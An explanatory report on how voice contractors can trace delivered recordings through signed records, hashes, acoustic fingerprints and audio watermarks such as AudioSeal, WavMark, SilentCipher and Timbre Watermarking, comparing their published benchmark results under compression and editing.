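# Tracing voice recordings after delivery: what audio watermarks and provenance records can show about use, sharing and alteration

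## What can be known about a voice file after it is delivered

Audio tracing methods are used to recognise a copy of a sound recording and establish where it came from. Some hide a signal in the sound, some attach a signed record to the file, and others keep a summary of the recording in a database. Much current work on these methods aims to distinguish AI-generated media from authentic recordings, but they are also relevant to a commercial problem. After a contractor (a voice actor, a narrator, or a firm that records speech for training AI systems) delivers files to a client under an agreement, the contractor cannot see what the client does with them.

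A contractor might deliver a ten-minute narration as an uncompressed WAV file. The client may copy it unchanged to another drive, re-encode it, say as an MP3 for a website, or edit it by cutting pauses, adjusting the tone or adding music underneath. The client may also pass the file to a third party, such as a production studio or a seller of training data. Sharing the file doesn't necessarily change it, so the third party's copy may be identical to the one the client was entitled to hold. In all these cases, the contractor's recording, or a piece of it, still exists and could be compared with the original.

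Three other uses may leave no visible copy of this kind. Someone can feed a few seconds of the narration to a zero-shot voice cloning system, which imitates a voice from a short sample without training on it. A developer can train a speech generator on the file, along with many hours of other people's speech. Both systems generate new audio in which a listener may recognise the contractor's voice, although the contractor never spoke the words. A developer can also train a speech recogniser, a program that turns speech into text, so its output contains no sound. The same file can be altered, shared and used for training. For example, a client may compress the narration and sell it to a firm that then trains a generator on it.

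### Why the file itself gives no notice

The contractor receives no notice of any of these events. An audio file is data that a program opens, so any report of the file's use has to come from that program.

Podcast publishers can get reports of listening from apps built to send them. In December 2018 NPR, the US public radio network, introduced Remote Audio Data, which lets a publisher write tags into an audio file at chosen points, along with a web address. When a listener reaches those points, a mobile app configured to read the tags sends anonymised data to that address, as described in WPSU's *After a year in development, RAD is being deployed for podcast listening* (2018). The specification, *Remote Audio Data (RAD)*, requires a reporting app and a receiving server as well as the tagged file, and it notes that the tags do not affect playback in other apps. An ordinary player therefore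 plays the file without sending any data. The system works only if whoever supplies the player cooperates, and a client who misuses a recording has no reason to do so.

Signed records are nearly an exception, because a record can be stored at a web address contained in the file, and a program that checks the file may contact that address. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA, 2025), which maintains the Content Credentials standard for signed records, says attackers could exploit this "phone home" behaviour and recommends that checking programs look for a separate record file instead.

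When a recording stays on the contractor's own server, every playback or download passes through a machine the contractor controls, which can log the account, time and network address behind each request. But the log cannot show what happens to a copy after it is downloaded. According to CJR's *NPR's move into podcasting analytics raises privacy concerns* (2018), podcast publishers had until recently found it hard to measure anything beyond the number of downloads. A contractor who must hand over files because the client needs them for editing or training faces the same limit from the day of delivery. Any trace yields information only when someone has a suspect copy and the means to check it.

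### Four kinds of trace

The Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) sorts the available tools into watermarks, fingerprints and metadata about a file's origin. It divides fingerprints into "hard" hashes, which find exact copies, and "soft" hashes, which find similar ones. Soft hashes of sound are usually called acoustic fingerprints. Metadata, watermarks and the two kinds of fingerprint have quite different requirements.

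| Trace | Where it sits | Who must act | What a check needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata and signed records | In the file alongside the sound, or in a separate store | The contractor writes or signs the record; later handlers must keep it | The record itself, and for a signed one, software that verifies the signature |
| Hash | In the contractor's own files | The contractor computes it from the delivered file | A copy identical to the last byte |
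| Acoustic fingerprint | In a database | The contractor or a service registers the recording, even years later | A copy that still sounds much the same, the same software, and the database |
| Watermark | In the sound | The contractor adds it before delivery | A copy in which the signal survives, the matching detector, and often a secret key |

Plain metadata, such as a name and date in the file's header, is the weakest kind of provenance record because anyone can edit it. A signed record, or manifest, is harder to falsify because altering it breaks the signature. C2PA also ties each manifest to its file through a hash, so any change to the file invalidates the manifest. However, a manifest can be lost when the file is shared. Young and colleagues note that some social media sites remove metadata from uploaded files, so a missing record is poor evidence of bad faith.

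A hash is a short number computed from the bytes of the file. Trimming a tenth of a second of silence or saving the narration as an MP3 changes the hash. A hash therefore works very well for showing that a disputed file is exactly the one the contractor delivered, but it is nearly useless for finding copies that anyone has processed.

An acoustic fingerprint can identify a recording even after some alteration. A program summarises how the recording sounds, stores the summary in a database, and later compares a suspect copy with every entry. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) tested several such programs. One, the open-source Chromaprint, ranked the right source first for every ten-second excerpt of speech. Fingerprinting also requires no change to the sound, so a contractor can register work delivered long ago.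 However, the risk of matching the wrong recording grows with the size of the database, and C2PA recommends that a person review any record retrieved this way.

Kazempourradi and colleagues also tested fingerprints and a watermark, the open-source AudioSeal, on the same altered copies of music and speech. AudioSeal carries a 16-bit code. Pooled over twenty kinds of alteration, the complete code was readable in 24% of copies, while the fingerprinting system Chromaprint recognised 67%. Neither handled changes of pitch, tempo or speed. The 24% depends heavily on the material and on which alterations are included in the average. In a separate part of the study, which used mostly speech and ten milder alterations such as MP3, AAC and faint noise, AudioSeal's complete code was readable in 98% of files.

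The comparison does not make fingerprints the better choice for a contractor, because they cannot distinguish between copies of the same narration sent to two clients. A watermark can carry a different code for each client, but it must be added before delivery. For human speech, it must also be a post-hoc watermark, which is one added to a recording that already exists.

Detecting a watermark usually doesn't require the original recording, which researchers call "blind" detection, but it may require a secret such as a key. In *Latent Secret Spin*, Coletta, Todisco and colleagues built a speech watermark whose placement depends on a key. Their detector scored 99.6% on unaltered marked speech with the right key and about 50%, equivalent to guessing, with a wrong one. Young and colleagues classify detectors by who can use them, with private ones limited to a small group, restricted ones licensed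 to trusted parties and public ones open to all. A public detector lets anyone who finds a file check it, but it also lets an attacker learn how the watermark works through repeated tests. With a private detector, a stranger who finds the narration cannot tell that it carries a code.

### Sample rate, compression and payload

A digital recording is a series of measurements of the sound wave, and its sample rate is the number of measurements per second, such as 48,000 for a 48 kHz file. A recording can only represent frequencies up to half its sample rate, so converting speech to 8 kHz, a rate typical of telephone lines, removes everything above 4 kHz, including any part of a watermark in that range.

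Kazempourradi and colleagues converted files marked with two versions of AudioSeal to 8 kHz and back. The detector then read 99.9% of the code's bits correctly in files marked with the base version, but only 50.5% in those marked with the streaming version, about what guessing would give. The base version concentrates its signal below about 2 kHz, while the streaming version places most of its energy between roughly 4 and 6 kHz. Listening to the marked files beforehand would have given little reason to prefer either version.

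Lossy compression can also damage a watermark. Codecs such as MP3, AAC and Opus shrink a file by discarding detail that people are unlikely to hear, which may include part of an inaudible watermark. Codecs built from neural networks can remove far more of the watermark.

The payload is the string of bits that a watermark carries. Sixteen bits allow 65,536 different codes, plenty for one contractor's client list. A zero-bit watermark has no payload and can only be present or absent. According to *MelShield* (2026), a paper on watermarking synthetic speech, longer payloads usually require a stronger signal, which can harm the sound or make reading less reliable. They also need a longer stretch of audio. In the tests in *A Comprehensive Real-World Assessment of Audio Watermarking Algorithms* (Özer, Choi and colleagues, 2025), AudioSeal carried 5.33 bits per second, or one complete 16-bit code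 about every three seconds.

### How to read an accuracy figure

Papers on watermarking report performance using different measures, and the same system can look very different depending on which is used. Bit accuracy is the share of payload bits that the detector reads correctly. Full-message accuracy is the share of files in which it reads every bit correctly. Full-message accuracy is more relevant to a contractor who wants to know which client's copy has turned up, because one wrong bit can turn one client's code into another's.

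Suppose a contractor recovers 1,000 altered files, each with a 16-bit code, and the detector achieves 95% bit accuracy. If bit errors are independent, the chance that all sixteen bits of a code are right is 0.95¹⁶, or about 0.44. The detector would therefore read the correct code from about 440 files and a code with at least one error from the other 560. To get the correct code from 95% of files, it would need a bit accuracy of about 99.7%.

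Independence is a strong assumption, because real errors tend to cluster. If one file in ten is so damaged that the detector's output is random, and the other nine are read perfectly, average bit accuracy is again 95%, but 90% of the codes are correct. Measured results can lie between these extremes. When Özer and colleagues applied audible but acceptable equalisation (an adjustment of the balance between low and high frequencies), AudioSeal kept 91% of its bits and 39% of its full messages, compared with the roughly 22% of messages expected if errors were independent. Bit accuracy alone therefore does not determine how many codes a contractor can use, and a paper that reports only bit accuracy omits the most important figure here, the share of codes recovered in full.

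The third measure concerns whether a watermark is present at all. A detector gives each file a score, and the file counts as marked if the score is above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more marked files but raises more false alarms, so a detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate. *SSTMark* (2026), a study of speech watermarking, follows the usual procedure. It set the threshold so that 1% of clean, unmarked speech was wrongly detected as marked, then kept that threshold for every altered copy. The result is called the detection rate at 1% false positives.

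Even if a detector wrongly flags only 1% of unmarked files, most of its alarms can be false. Suppose a contractor scans 10,000 files from the internet, 20 of which are marked copies of its work, with a detector that catches 90% of marked files. It would find about 18 of the 20 copies, but it would also flag about 100 unrelated files.

### Survival, discovery and proof

Researchers can test whether a trace survives by altering marked files in a laboratory and running the detector on them. Nearly all the published numbers come from tests of this kind.

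Even an accurate detector can identify a watermarked copy only after someone finds it. The Digital Watermarking Alliance's *Locating Content Online*, a page from an industry group, describes search services that crawl the web for watermarked content and tell the owner where they found it. These services can only check files they can reach, so a copy on a client's internal drive, or in a training set that one company sells privately to another, is likely to go undiscovered however robust its watermark. Fingerprints and signed records have the same limitation.

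A match can also happen by chance. With a 16-bit payload, random bits agree with one particular code about once in 65,000 tries. That risk is small if the contractor suspects one client from the start, but if it compares the result with the codes of 200 clients, the chance of an accidental match to at least one of them rises to about 0.3%. It is harder to estimate how often the detector reports a watermark in unmarked audio. Kazempourradi and colleagues ran AudioSeal's detector on 46 unmarked clips and got no false alarms, but a sample that small is still compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 7.7%. To show a rate below 0.1%, they would have needed 3,688 unmarked recordings with no false alarms. They advise treating a match as a pointer to a candidate record that someone must then confirm.

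C2PA explains that a valid signed record shows who signed it and that nobody has tampered with it since, but not whether the signer's statements are true. Even a perfect reading of a client's watermark code shows only that the file came from that client's copy. The client may have sold the copy, a subcontractor may have lost it, or a thief may have taken it from either of them. The agreement may also have allowed the transfer.

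## AudioSeal: how a watermark is hidden in speech and read back

Researchers at Meta, the French institute Inria and the Paris laboratory Kyutai developed AudioSeal, the watermark behind several of the figures above. *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking* (San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) presents it as a way to recognise AI-generated speech. A company would mark everything its speech generator produces. But the speech does not have to be synthetic, so a contractor can also apply AudioSeal to a studio recording. The thesis *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) classes it as a post-hoc watermark, meaning one added to existing audio, and its developers trained it on 4,500 hours of recorded human speech.

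The current release of Meta's *AudioSeal*, 0.2.0, contains a generator, which produces the mark, and a detector, which looks for it and reads an optional 16-bit payload, according to its package page. A second pair of models can mark audio as it streams in. The MIT licence permits commercial use and covers the trained models as well as the code. The package page dates the release to December 2024, but the changelog gives 9 December 2025, which is more plausible because the previous versions date from April 2025.

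### The generator and the detector

The generator is a neural network that takes a recording and outputs the watermark, a much fainter waveform of the same length. Adding the watermark to the recording, sample by sample, gives the marked file. The first half of the network condenses the recording into lists of numbers that describe the sound, one list for every 320 samples, or 50 per second at a 16 kHz sample rate. The second half expands these lists into the watermark. Both halves follow the design of EnCodec, Meta's neural codec.

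The network adds the payload, a 16-bit code, between its two halves. For each bit, it has learned two lists of numbers, one for 0 and one for 1. To write a code, it selects the list that matches each bit, adds the 16 lists together, and adds the total to its description of the sound at every time step. The whole code therefore runs through the entire recording, so an excerpt from the middle also carries it.

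For every sample of a suspect file, the detector outputs the probability that a watermark is present, along with a value for each of the payload's 16 bits. To judge the whole file, the software averages the probabilities and by default reports a watermark if the average is above 0.5. It then reads the payload by averaging each bit's values over the samples it has classed as marked.

The file-level average can mislead a contractor. If a podcast uses 30 seconds of a marked narration in a ten-minute episode, even perfect scores for those 30 seconds give an average of about 0.05, and the software reports no watermark. The contractor would have to look at the individual scores or run the detector on short sections.

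### Training against damage

San Roman and colleagues trained both networks together on one-second clips. In each round, the generator marks a clip, the training software damages it, and the detector estimates which samples still carry the mark. The software then adjusts both networks to reduce the errors, so the generator learns to make marks that this detector can find.

The software damages the marked audio in two stages. It first picks five stretches, each a tenth of a second long. It replaces each one with the unmarked original (40% of the time), silence (20%) or another recording (20%), and leaves the rest unchanged. This teaches the detector to follow a watermark that stops and starts. The software then applies one simulated edit, such as a filter, noise, an echo or a change of speed. It is more likely to choose edits that the detector handles badly.

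Training works by tracing each error backwards through every processing step to find out how the generator should change, but errors can't be traced through an MP3 encoder. The software works around this by compressing the clip, then tracing errors back as if the encoder had changed nothing.

### Hiding the mark under louder sound

If the generator were trained only for detection, it could succeed by making the watermark loud. San Roman and colleagues therefore penalised audible changes in four ways. The first penalty limits the overall strength of the watermark. The second compares the spectrograms of the marked and original clips, which show how much energy a sound has at each frequency over time. The third uses additional networks trained to tell the two clips apart. The fourth, which has the largest weight, relies on auditory masking.

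Masking occurs when a louder sound makes a quieter one inaudible because they occur at the same time and at similar frequencies. A faint hiss that a listener notices in a pause may disappear under a vowel. Watermark designers use this to hide more signal where the speech is already loud.

To apply the idea, the training software divides the speech and the watermark into frequency bands and short time windows. For each band and window, it calculates

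l = loudness of the watermark − loudness of the speech

and then adds up all the values of l, each multiplied by a weight. The weights come from the softmax function, which gives nearly all the weight to the largest values. Suppose the watermark is 40 decibels quieter than the speech in one window and 10 decibels quieter in another. The second window then accounts for practically the whole penalty, and the generator learns to reduce the watermark there. It gains almost nothing by making the first window quieter still.

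The resulting watermark rises and falls with the voice and is fairly strong. San Roman and colleagues measured a signal-to-noise ratio of 26 decibels, meaning the speech had about 400 times the power of the watermark. WavMark, an earlier system, reached 38 decibels, so its watermark had about a seventeenth of the power of AudioSeal's. Yet listeners rated AudioSeal's files at 77 out of 100, WavMark's at 72 and the untouched originals at 80. The margins of error for the two systems overlap, so the test does not establish that AudioSeal sounds better, but it suggests that a much stronger watermark need not sound worse if it is in the right place.

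Masking also affects which edits a watermark survives. The base version of AudioSeal keeps its signal at low frequencies because speech typically has most of its energy there. When San Roman and colleagues filtered out everything below 1,500 Hz, the detector's accuracy fell to 61%, while WavMark, which uses higher frequencies, still scored 100%. They consider this weakness acceptable because such a filter also ruins the speech. In *LambdaMark*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) raise the more serious objection that if the watermark always follows the loud parts of the speech, an attacker can learn where to look for it and what it looks like.

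### Finding the stretches that still carry the mark

The detector scores each audio sample separately, so a contractor can use it to examine a spliced file. If someone replaces four seconds of a marked narration with a cloned voice saying something else, the scores should be high up to the splice, drop for about four seconds and then rise again. The same method can locate a short piece of the narration inside somebody else's production.

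San Roman and colleagues tested this by marking a randomly placed segment in each of their ten-second clips. They scored the detector by dividing the overlap between the detected segment and the true one by the total length the two covered, so a perfect match scores 1. For a one-second segment, they give AudioSeal's score as 0.99 in the main text but 0.802 in an appendix, without explaining the difference. A score of 0.99 would mean the detector misplaced the boundaries by about a hundredth of a second in total, while 0.802 would mean an error of roughly a fifth to a quarter of a second, long enough to contain a short word. WavMark scored 0.35 on the same test.

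A drop in the scores shows only that the detector found no watermark in that passage. The cause could be inserted speech, added silence, or processing that destroyed the watermark. The scores also don't show what words were there before.

Deletions are harder still to detect. If an editor cuts the word "not" from a sentence, the marked audio on either side is joined together, and the scores may stay high throughout. The payload doesn't reveal the cut, because it repeats the same code everywhere and contains no position numbers. An editor could also rearrange sentences without leaving a gap in the watermark. To find out what someone removed or moved, the contractor has to compare the file with the original recording.

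### WavMark, Timbre Watermarking and SilentCipher

WavMark hides and recovers the message with the same neural network, which is invertible, meaning it can run backwards. The example code in WavMark's *AI-based Audio Watermarking Tool* writes 32 bits into one second of audio (16,000 samples). Some of these bits form a fixed pattern that marks where a message begins. *XAttnMark*, a paper on a later watermark, reports 16 bits for the pattern and 16 for the message, while San Roman and colleagues describe a 10-bit pattern in WavMark's standard search.

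WavMark's detector checks for this pattern every twentieth of a second along the file, and if the file is unmarked, it has to try every position. On unmarked clips of one to ten seconds, San Roman and colleagues measured an average detection time of 1.7 seconds for WavMark and about 3 milliseconds for AudioSeal. This difference matters when scanning thousands of files, because most will be unmarked.

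They also found that WavMark's output for unmarked speech leans towards 0, so a code with many zeros matches by accident more often than a calculation that treats each bit as a coin toss would suggest. AudioSeal does not rely on that calculation because it has a separate output for whether a watermark is present, trained on both marked and unmarked audio.

Timbre Watermarking also works on the spectrogram and repeats the message along the time axis, so a short excerpt can still contain a complete copy. SilentCipher, from Sony, hides its message in the spectrogram too, but limits how strong the watermark can be relative to the recording. Sony offers models for 16 kHz and 44.1 kHz audio, which makes SilentCipher particularly relevant to studio work.

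Özer and colleagues compared all four systems in their benchmark, RAW-Bench, using uncompressed speech, music and environmental sounds. They set each system to carry about five bits per second. The table gives their results for files that were not altered after marking. The quality score is a computed estimate of how close the marked file sounds to the original, with a maximum of about 5.

| System | Bit accuracy | Full-message accuracy | Signal-to-noise ratio | Quality score |
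|---|---|---|---|---|
| AudioSeal | 99.7% | 96.2% | 22.7 dB | 4.93 |
| SilentCipher | 99.9% | 99.3% | 49.1 dB | 4.98 |
| Timbre Watermarking | 100% | 100% | 21.9 dB | 4.59 |
| WavMark | 99.8% | 99.3% | 35.9 dB | 4.91 |

AudioSeal and Timbre Watermarking add marks of nearly equal strength, but AudioSeal has a clearly better quality score, as one would expect if masking works. However, AudioSeal returned a wrong code for 3.8% of unaltered files, while Timbre Watermarking made no reading errors. Özer and colleagues cut AudioSeal's error rate to 0.3% by retraining it on their own, more varied material, so the errors do not seem inherent to the design.

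### A conflict over AudioSeal's payload

Li and colleagues, by contrast, report that on unaltered speech AudioSeal's detector recognised every marked clip but read only 51.9% of the payload bits correctly, barely better than guessing. A contractor with such a detector could tell that a file was marked but not which code it carried.

They offer no explanation, and no documented cause has emerged, but their detailed figures include a clue. The share of correct bits was 49.94% after each of seven different alterations, including an echo, a low-pass filter and a doubling of the volume. With 100 clips and 16 bits per clip, that is 799 correct bits out of 1,600 each time. Seven different alterations would be unlikely to produce exactly the same number of errors.

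Perhaps the detector read the codes correctly but the test compared them with the wrong ones. This mistake is easy to make because AudioSeal writes a random code if the user does not supply one. A detector that returned the same bits for every file could produce the same pattern. A software fault may also have been responsible, since the AudioSeal changelog lists a fix in release 0.2.0 to how the program loads codes supplied by users. None of these explanations has been confirmed.

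The higher figure is more credible because Kazempourradi and colleagues could not have recovered complete codes from 98% of mildly altered files if the detector read bits at random. Still, the conflict shows that a setup can detect watermarks perfectly and fail to return a single usable code. A contractor should therefore supply the code explicitly and read it back from every file before delivery.

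### Marking a studio recording

The ten-minute narration, recorded at 48 kHz, can contain frequencies up to 24 kHz. AudioSeal's developers trained it on 16 kHz audio, which can only hold frequencies up to 8 kHz. If the contractor converted the narration to 16 kHz, watermarked it and delivered that version, the client would lose the upper two-thirds of the frequency range.

The contractor can avoid this by making a temporary 16 kHz copy, generating the watermark from it, converting only the watermark to 48 kHz, and adding that to the full-quality recording. This leaves everything above 8 kHz unchanged. *Watermark Stress Test*, an online demonstration of AudioSeal, also leaves those frequencies unchanged. For consistent results, it mixes the audio to mono and sets it to a standard loudness before marking.

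According to Meta's instructions, the default model should also work for most speech at 48 kHz, but release 0.2.0 phases out automatic conversion between sample rates. If a 48 kHz file isn't converted first, the network treats one second of speech as three seconds of much deeper speech. The watermark might then read correctly at 48 kHz but fail after the client converts the file to 16 kHz, so it makes sense to test the marked file at both rates.

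The contractor should finish editing and mastering before adding the watermark, because equalisation or noise reduction applied afterwards could weaken it. The contractor also needs to keep the unmarked original and a note of which code went to which client. It needs a copy of the matching detector too, because the standard and streaming generators have separate detectors and it may not need to read the code until years later.

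### What a public detector lets others do

San Roman and colleagues advise keeping the detector's weights secret. In their tests, attackers with access to the detector could usually defeat it while keeping the audio quality high, and attackers without it had to degrade the sound much more. But the weights of Meta's standard *AudioSeal* detector are available to download from Hugging Face. A client can use them to discover that a narration is watermarked, read the code embedded in it, and check whether an edit has removed the watermark. Meta has also published the training code, so a contractor with enough computing power and expertise could train its own generator and detector and keep the detector private.

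A public detector also makes a watermark easier to forge. Faziludeen, Sankar and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of watermarking AI-generated speech using AudioSeal*, added forged marks to 1,600 recordings of genuine speech. At the standard threshold, the detector accepted 22% of the forgeries when the forger had no access to the detector, and 60% when the forger could see its scores. The study tested only whether the detector reported a watermark, not which code it read.

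The generator is also public and can write any 16-bit code into any recording, so someone who wants a particular code in a file does not need an attack of this kind. A client accused of leaking the narration could therefore argue that someone else put its code into another copy, and the watermark alone could not disprove this.

A secret key makes forgery by outsiders harder. UPLEX's documentation for audiowmark, another open-source watermarking program, recommends using one because without it other people can read the message and remove the watermark with no loss of quality. But the contractor holds both the key and the list of codes, so the key can't disprove a client's claim that the contractor was the one who marked the leaked copy. To rebut that claim, the contractor would need evidence from outside the watermark, such as a record of how and where the copy was found.

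## RAW-Bench: what ordinary editing and re-encoding do to a watermark

A watermark code can point to a client only if the detector can still read it after the client has worked on the file. RAW-Bench, the Robust Audio Watermarking Benchmark, tests whether it can for AudioSeal, SilentCipher, Timbre Watermarking and WavMark. Özer and colleagues, of Sony AI and Sony Group, presented the benchmark at the Interspeech conference in 2025. Three of them had also helped build SilentCipher, which did poorly on several of the tests.

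### Twenty edits at two strengths

The test recordings came from nine public collections of speech, music and environmental sounds. All were uncompressed, with a sample rate of at least 44.1 kHz, so earlier compression could not affect the results. Özer and colleagues watermarked the recordings with each system and applied 20 kinds of distortion, one at a time.

Five expert listeners helped to divide the range of strengths for most distortions into "loose" settings, which a listener would not notice, and "strict" settings, which are audible but acceptable. For example, added noise is loose if the recording has at least 10,000 times the power of the noise, and strict if it has between 100 and 10,000 times the power. Normal production work can easily reach the strict range, because a client may want the edit to be heard.

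The table shows the share of files from which each detector recovered the full message under strict settings. It covers the edits a voice file is most likely to undergo.

| Edit | AudioSeal | SilentCipher | Timbre Watermarking | WavMark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MP3 | 92% | 14% | 92% | 29% |
| OGG | 95% | 22% | 97% | 79% |
| AAC | 96% | 75% | 99% or more | 99% or more |
| Volume change | 91% | 99% or more | 99% or more | 94% |
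| Equalisation | 39% | 69% | 99% or more | 98% |
| Reverberation | 22% | 45% | 57% | 73% |
| Time stretching | 72% | 0% | 90% | 60% |
| Polarity inversion | 0% | 98% | 99% or more | 99% or more |
| Time offset of up to 0.1 seconds | 6% | 24% | 99% or more | 99% or more |

These figures pool all three kinds of sound. For speech alone, averaged over all 20 distortions, Özer and colleagues recovered 78% of full messages with Timbre Watermarking, 77% with WavMark, 72% with AudioSeal and 62% with SilentCipher. The averages include two neural codecs, which destroyed nearly every message except some of AudioSeal's. Timbre Watermarking did better than AudioSeal even though its messages were 30 bits long and AudioSeal's were 16, and longer messages are harder to recover in full. But Timbre Watermarking had the lowest sound quality of the four.

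### Why each edit does damage

An MP3 encoder drops or coarsely stores the details that louder sounds mask, which are also the details that carry an inaudible watermark. AudioSeal lost little under MP3 compression. Its developers trained it against MP3, and its signal lies at the low frequencies where speech is strongest, which an encoder is most likely to keep. Other codecs discard different details, and AAC at the same range of bitrates had almost no effect on WavMark.

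Equalisation changes the balance of the mark's frequencies from the one the detector learned. AudioSeal may be vulnerable to this because it depends on low frequencies. It also lost 43% of its messages to filters that removed sound below a cutoff of at most 500 Hz. Özer and colleagues list the largest boost or cut in their equalisation test as 0.75 decibels, a change of about 9% in amplitude. If the unit is correct, routine mastering could do more harm than the table shows, because studio adjustments of several decibels are common.

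Reverberation adds delayed, fading copies of a sound to the original. The copies of the watermark overlap with one another and with later speech, which blurs any pattern that depends on timing. In the strict setting, the added reverberation had 25% to 100% of the original sound's power, and no system kept more than 73% of its messages.

Time stretching makes a recording longer or shorter without changing its pitch, for instance to fit a narration to a video. The software typically cuts the sound into short overlapping pieces, moves them apart or closer together, and blends the joins. This changes the watermark's speed and blurs some of its detail. SilentCipher recovered no full messages after strict stretching, and only 20% when the speed changed by no more than 5%.

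Inverting the polarity of a recording multiplies every sample by −1, so peaks become troughs. A miswired cable or one button in an editing program can do it, and the result normally sounds identical. AudioSeal's mark is a waveform added to the speech, so the inversion flips the mark too. The detector then read only 18% of the bits correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, because it read most bits as their opposite. Timbre Watermarking avoids this problem because it hides its message in the strength of each frequency, which inversion does not change.

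Fortunately, polarity inversion is perfectly reversible. A contractor using AudioSeal can flip the suspect file back and run the detector on both versions.

### The same bit accuracy, different numbers of messages

After equalisation, AudioSeal and SilentCipher had almost the same bit accuracy, 91% and 92%. But SilentCipher recovered 69% of its messages in full and AudioSeal only 39%, even though SilentCipher's messages were longer. This is probably because SilentCipher's errors were concentrated in fewer files.

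A test with higher bit accuracy can even yield fewer correct messages. With strict background hiss, WavMark read 83% of its bits and 74% of its messages, while with strict reverberation, AudioSeal read 87% of its bits but only 22% of its messages.

Bit accuracy also measures slightly different things for different systems. WavMark scored 0% after neural compression, while random guessing would score about 50%. The test probably counted every bit as wrong when WavMark could not find its fixed pattern. Such a file can't be traced to any client, but it won't be traced to the wrong one either. AudioSeal has no fixed pattern, so it can return a code that looks valid but has one or two wrong bits, which could point to the wrong client.

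### What retraining repaired

Özer and colleagues then retrained AudioSeal and SilentCipher with the strict versions of the same distortions. The table shows the share of full messages before and after retraining.

| Edit | AudioSeal before | AudioSeal after | SilentCipher before | SilentCipher after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MP3 | 92% | 99% or more | 14% | 85% |
| Equalisation | 39% | 62% | 69% | 97% |
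| Reverberation | 22% | 41% | 45% | 95% |
| Time stretching | 72% | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Polarity inversion | 0% | 72% | 98% | 98% |
| Time offset | 6% | 3% | 24% | 74% |

AudioSeal's gains came with a slight rise in measured sound quality. SilentCipher's gains may not come from the training alone, because Özer and colleagues also allowed it a louder mark. Its signal-to-noise ratio fell from 49 to 32 decibels, so the new mark had roughly 50 times the power of the old one. The computed quality score fell only from 4.98 to 4.88, so the gains may still justify the louder mark for speech.

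Some failures remained after retraining. After strict time stretching, SilentCipher still recovered no full messages, although its bit accuracy rose from 41% to 54%. When the speed changed by no more than 5%, the share of messages it recovered in full rose from 20% to 37%. Training on more examples of time offsets did not help AudioSeal, possibly because of a limit in its design. The improvements also apply to distortions used in retraining, so they are weak evidence about other edits. The retraining material consisted of about 1,250 hours of music and only 40 hours of speech. A contractor who retrains a system for narration should probably use far more speech than music.

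### AudioMarkBench and VoxWatermark

RAW-Bench followed *AudioMarkBench* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024), which compared AudioSeal, Timbre Watermarking and WavMark. The comparison used 20,000 clips in 25 languages from Common Voice, a public collection of volunteers' speech, and 20,000 from English audiobooks. The clips lasted at most five seconds and had a sample rate of 16 kHz. For each system, Liu and colleagues set a threshold that kept both missed watermarks and false alarms below 1% on unaltered files. They then counted how many watermarked clips the detector missed after each of twelve edits.

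Time stretching, echo and filtering caused few missed watermarks as long as the speech still sounded good, but the Opus codec caused many. AudioSeal was the most robust system overall and WavMark the least, because noise or MP3 compression could remove WavMark's watermark without spoiling the sound.

AudioMarkBench also compared speakers, which RAW-Bench did not. When noise was added, all the systems missed watermarks more often in women's voices than in men's. Results also differed noticeably between languages, but not consistently between age groups. An average over many speakers can therefore overstate how reliably a watermark will be detected in a particular narrator's voice.

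The more recent *VoxWatermark* (Sedaghati, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest collection. It applied ten watermarking methods to speech in 25 languages and produced about 126,500 hours of clean, marked and distorted audio. Four of the methods use neural networks (AudioSeal, WavMark, Timbre Watermarking and Perth), and six are older techniques, such as adding faint echoes or changing the least significant bit of each sample.

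Sedaghati and colleagues trained one general detector to judge whether a clip carries a watermark, whichever method produced it. Unlike RAW-Bench, they did not report how well each method's own detector read its messages. The general detector classified 84% of clips correctly on methods seen in training, including AudioSeal. On three methods it had not seen, it recognised only 9% of undistorted marked clips in one test and 31% in another. After time stretching, background noise or neural compression, it gave a marked clip a higher score than an unmarked one about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

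The detector had missed most of the watermarks even before the edits, so these low scores do not mean that the edits destroyed them. The scores show that a general tool of this kind cannot yet replace the matching detector.

### Why tests of the same system disagree

The results disagree partly because the tests measure different things. *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* (Juvela, 2026) measured only whether a detector could tell marked clips from unmarked ones, with false alarms held at 1%. After room reverberation, AudioSeal detected 82% of marked clips. In RAW-Bench, it recovered the full message from 22% of clips under strict reverberation settings and 72% under loose ones. The rooms were different, but the two results are compatible because a detector can still find a watermark when it can't recover the whole message.

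Edits with the same name can also differ greatly. In RAW-Bench, a low-pass filter removed frequencies above a cutoff of at least 3.5 kHz, and at least 99% of WavMark's messages survived. Chernin and Fetaya (2026), in *CRAW*, used a 2 kHz cutoff and could no longer detect WavMark in any clip.

WavMark's results for MP3 are the most confusing because the studies disagree. RAW-Bench recovered 29% of WavMark messages in full in the strict setting and 34% in the loose one, at bitrates from 64 to 256 kilobits per second. But Kazempourradi and colleagues recovered every message after MP3 compression at 64, 128 and 320 kilobits, and Juvela detected the watermark in every clip at 32 kilobits.

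AudioMarkBench's poor result for WavMark is the easiest of these to explain. The benchmark used bitrates as low as 8 kilobits per second and counted a clip as missed unless the detector found WavMark's fixed pattern exactly. In Chernin and Fetaya's figures, where 1 is perfect detection, WavMark scored 0.96 at 24 kilobits per second, 0.39 at 16 and 0 at 8. Juvela's test was also easier to pass than AudioMarkBench's, because his software had the starting point of each message and averaged copies of one code over clips of up to ten seconds.

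The remaining two studies, RAW-Bench and Kazempourradi and colleagues, both required the complete message and used similar bitrates. Their recordings may account for part of the gap. Kazempourradi and colleagues mostly used audiobook speech with nothing above 8 kHz, even in the versions they converted to 48 kHz. RAW-Bench used full-range recordings, in which an encoder must spread the same amount of data over more frequencies and so stores each one more coarsely. Clip length may also matter, since RAW-Bench's settings imply about three seconds of audio for each WavMark message, and a longer clip contains more copies of the message to read.

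Neither explanation is fully convincing. An encoder at 256 kilobits has more data than it needs, yet WavMark did barely better in the loose setting, so a detail of the test software could also be responsible. Still, studio narration is more like RAW-Bench's material than like the audiobook clips, so the low figure is a reason for a contractor considering WavMark to run its own test.

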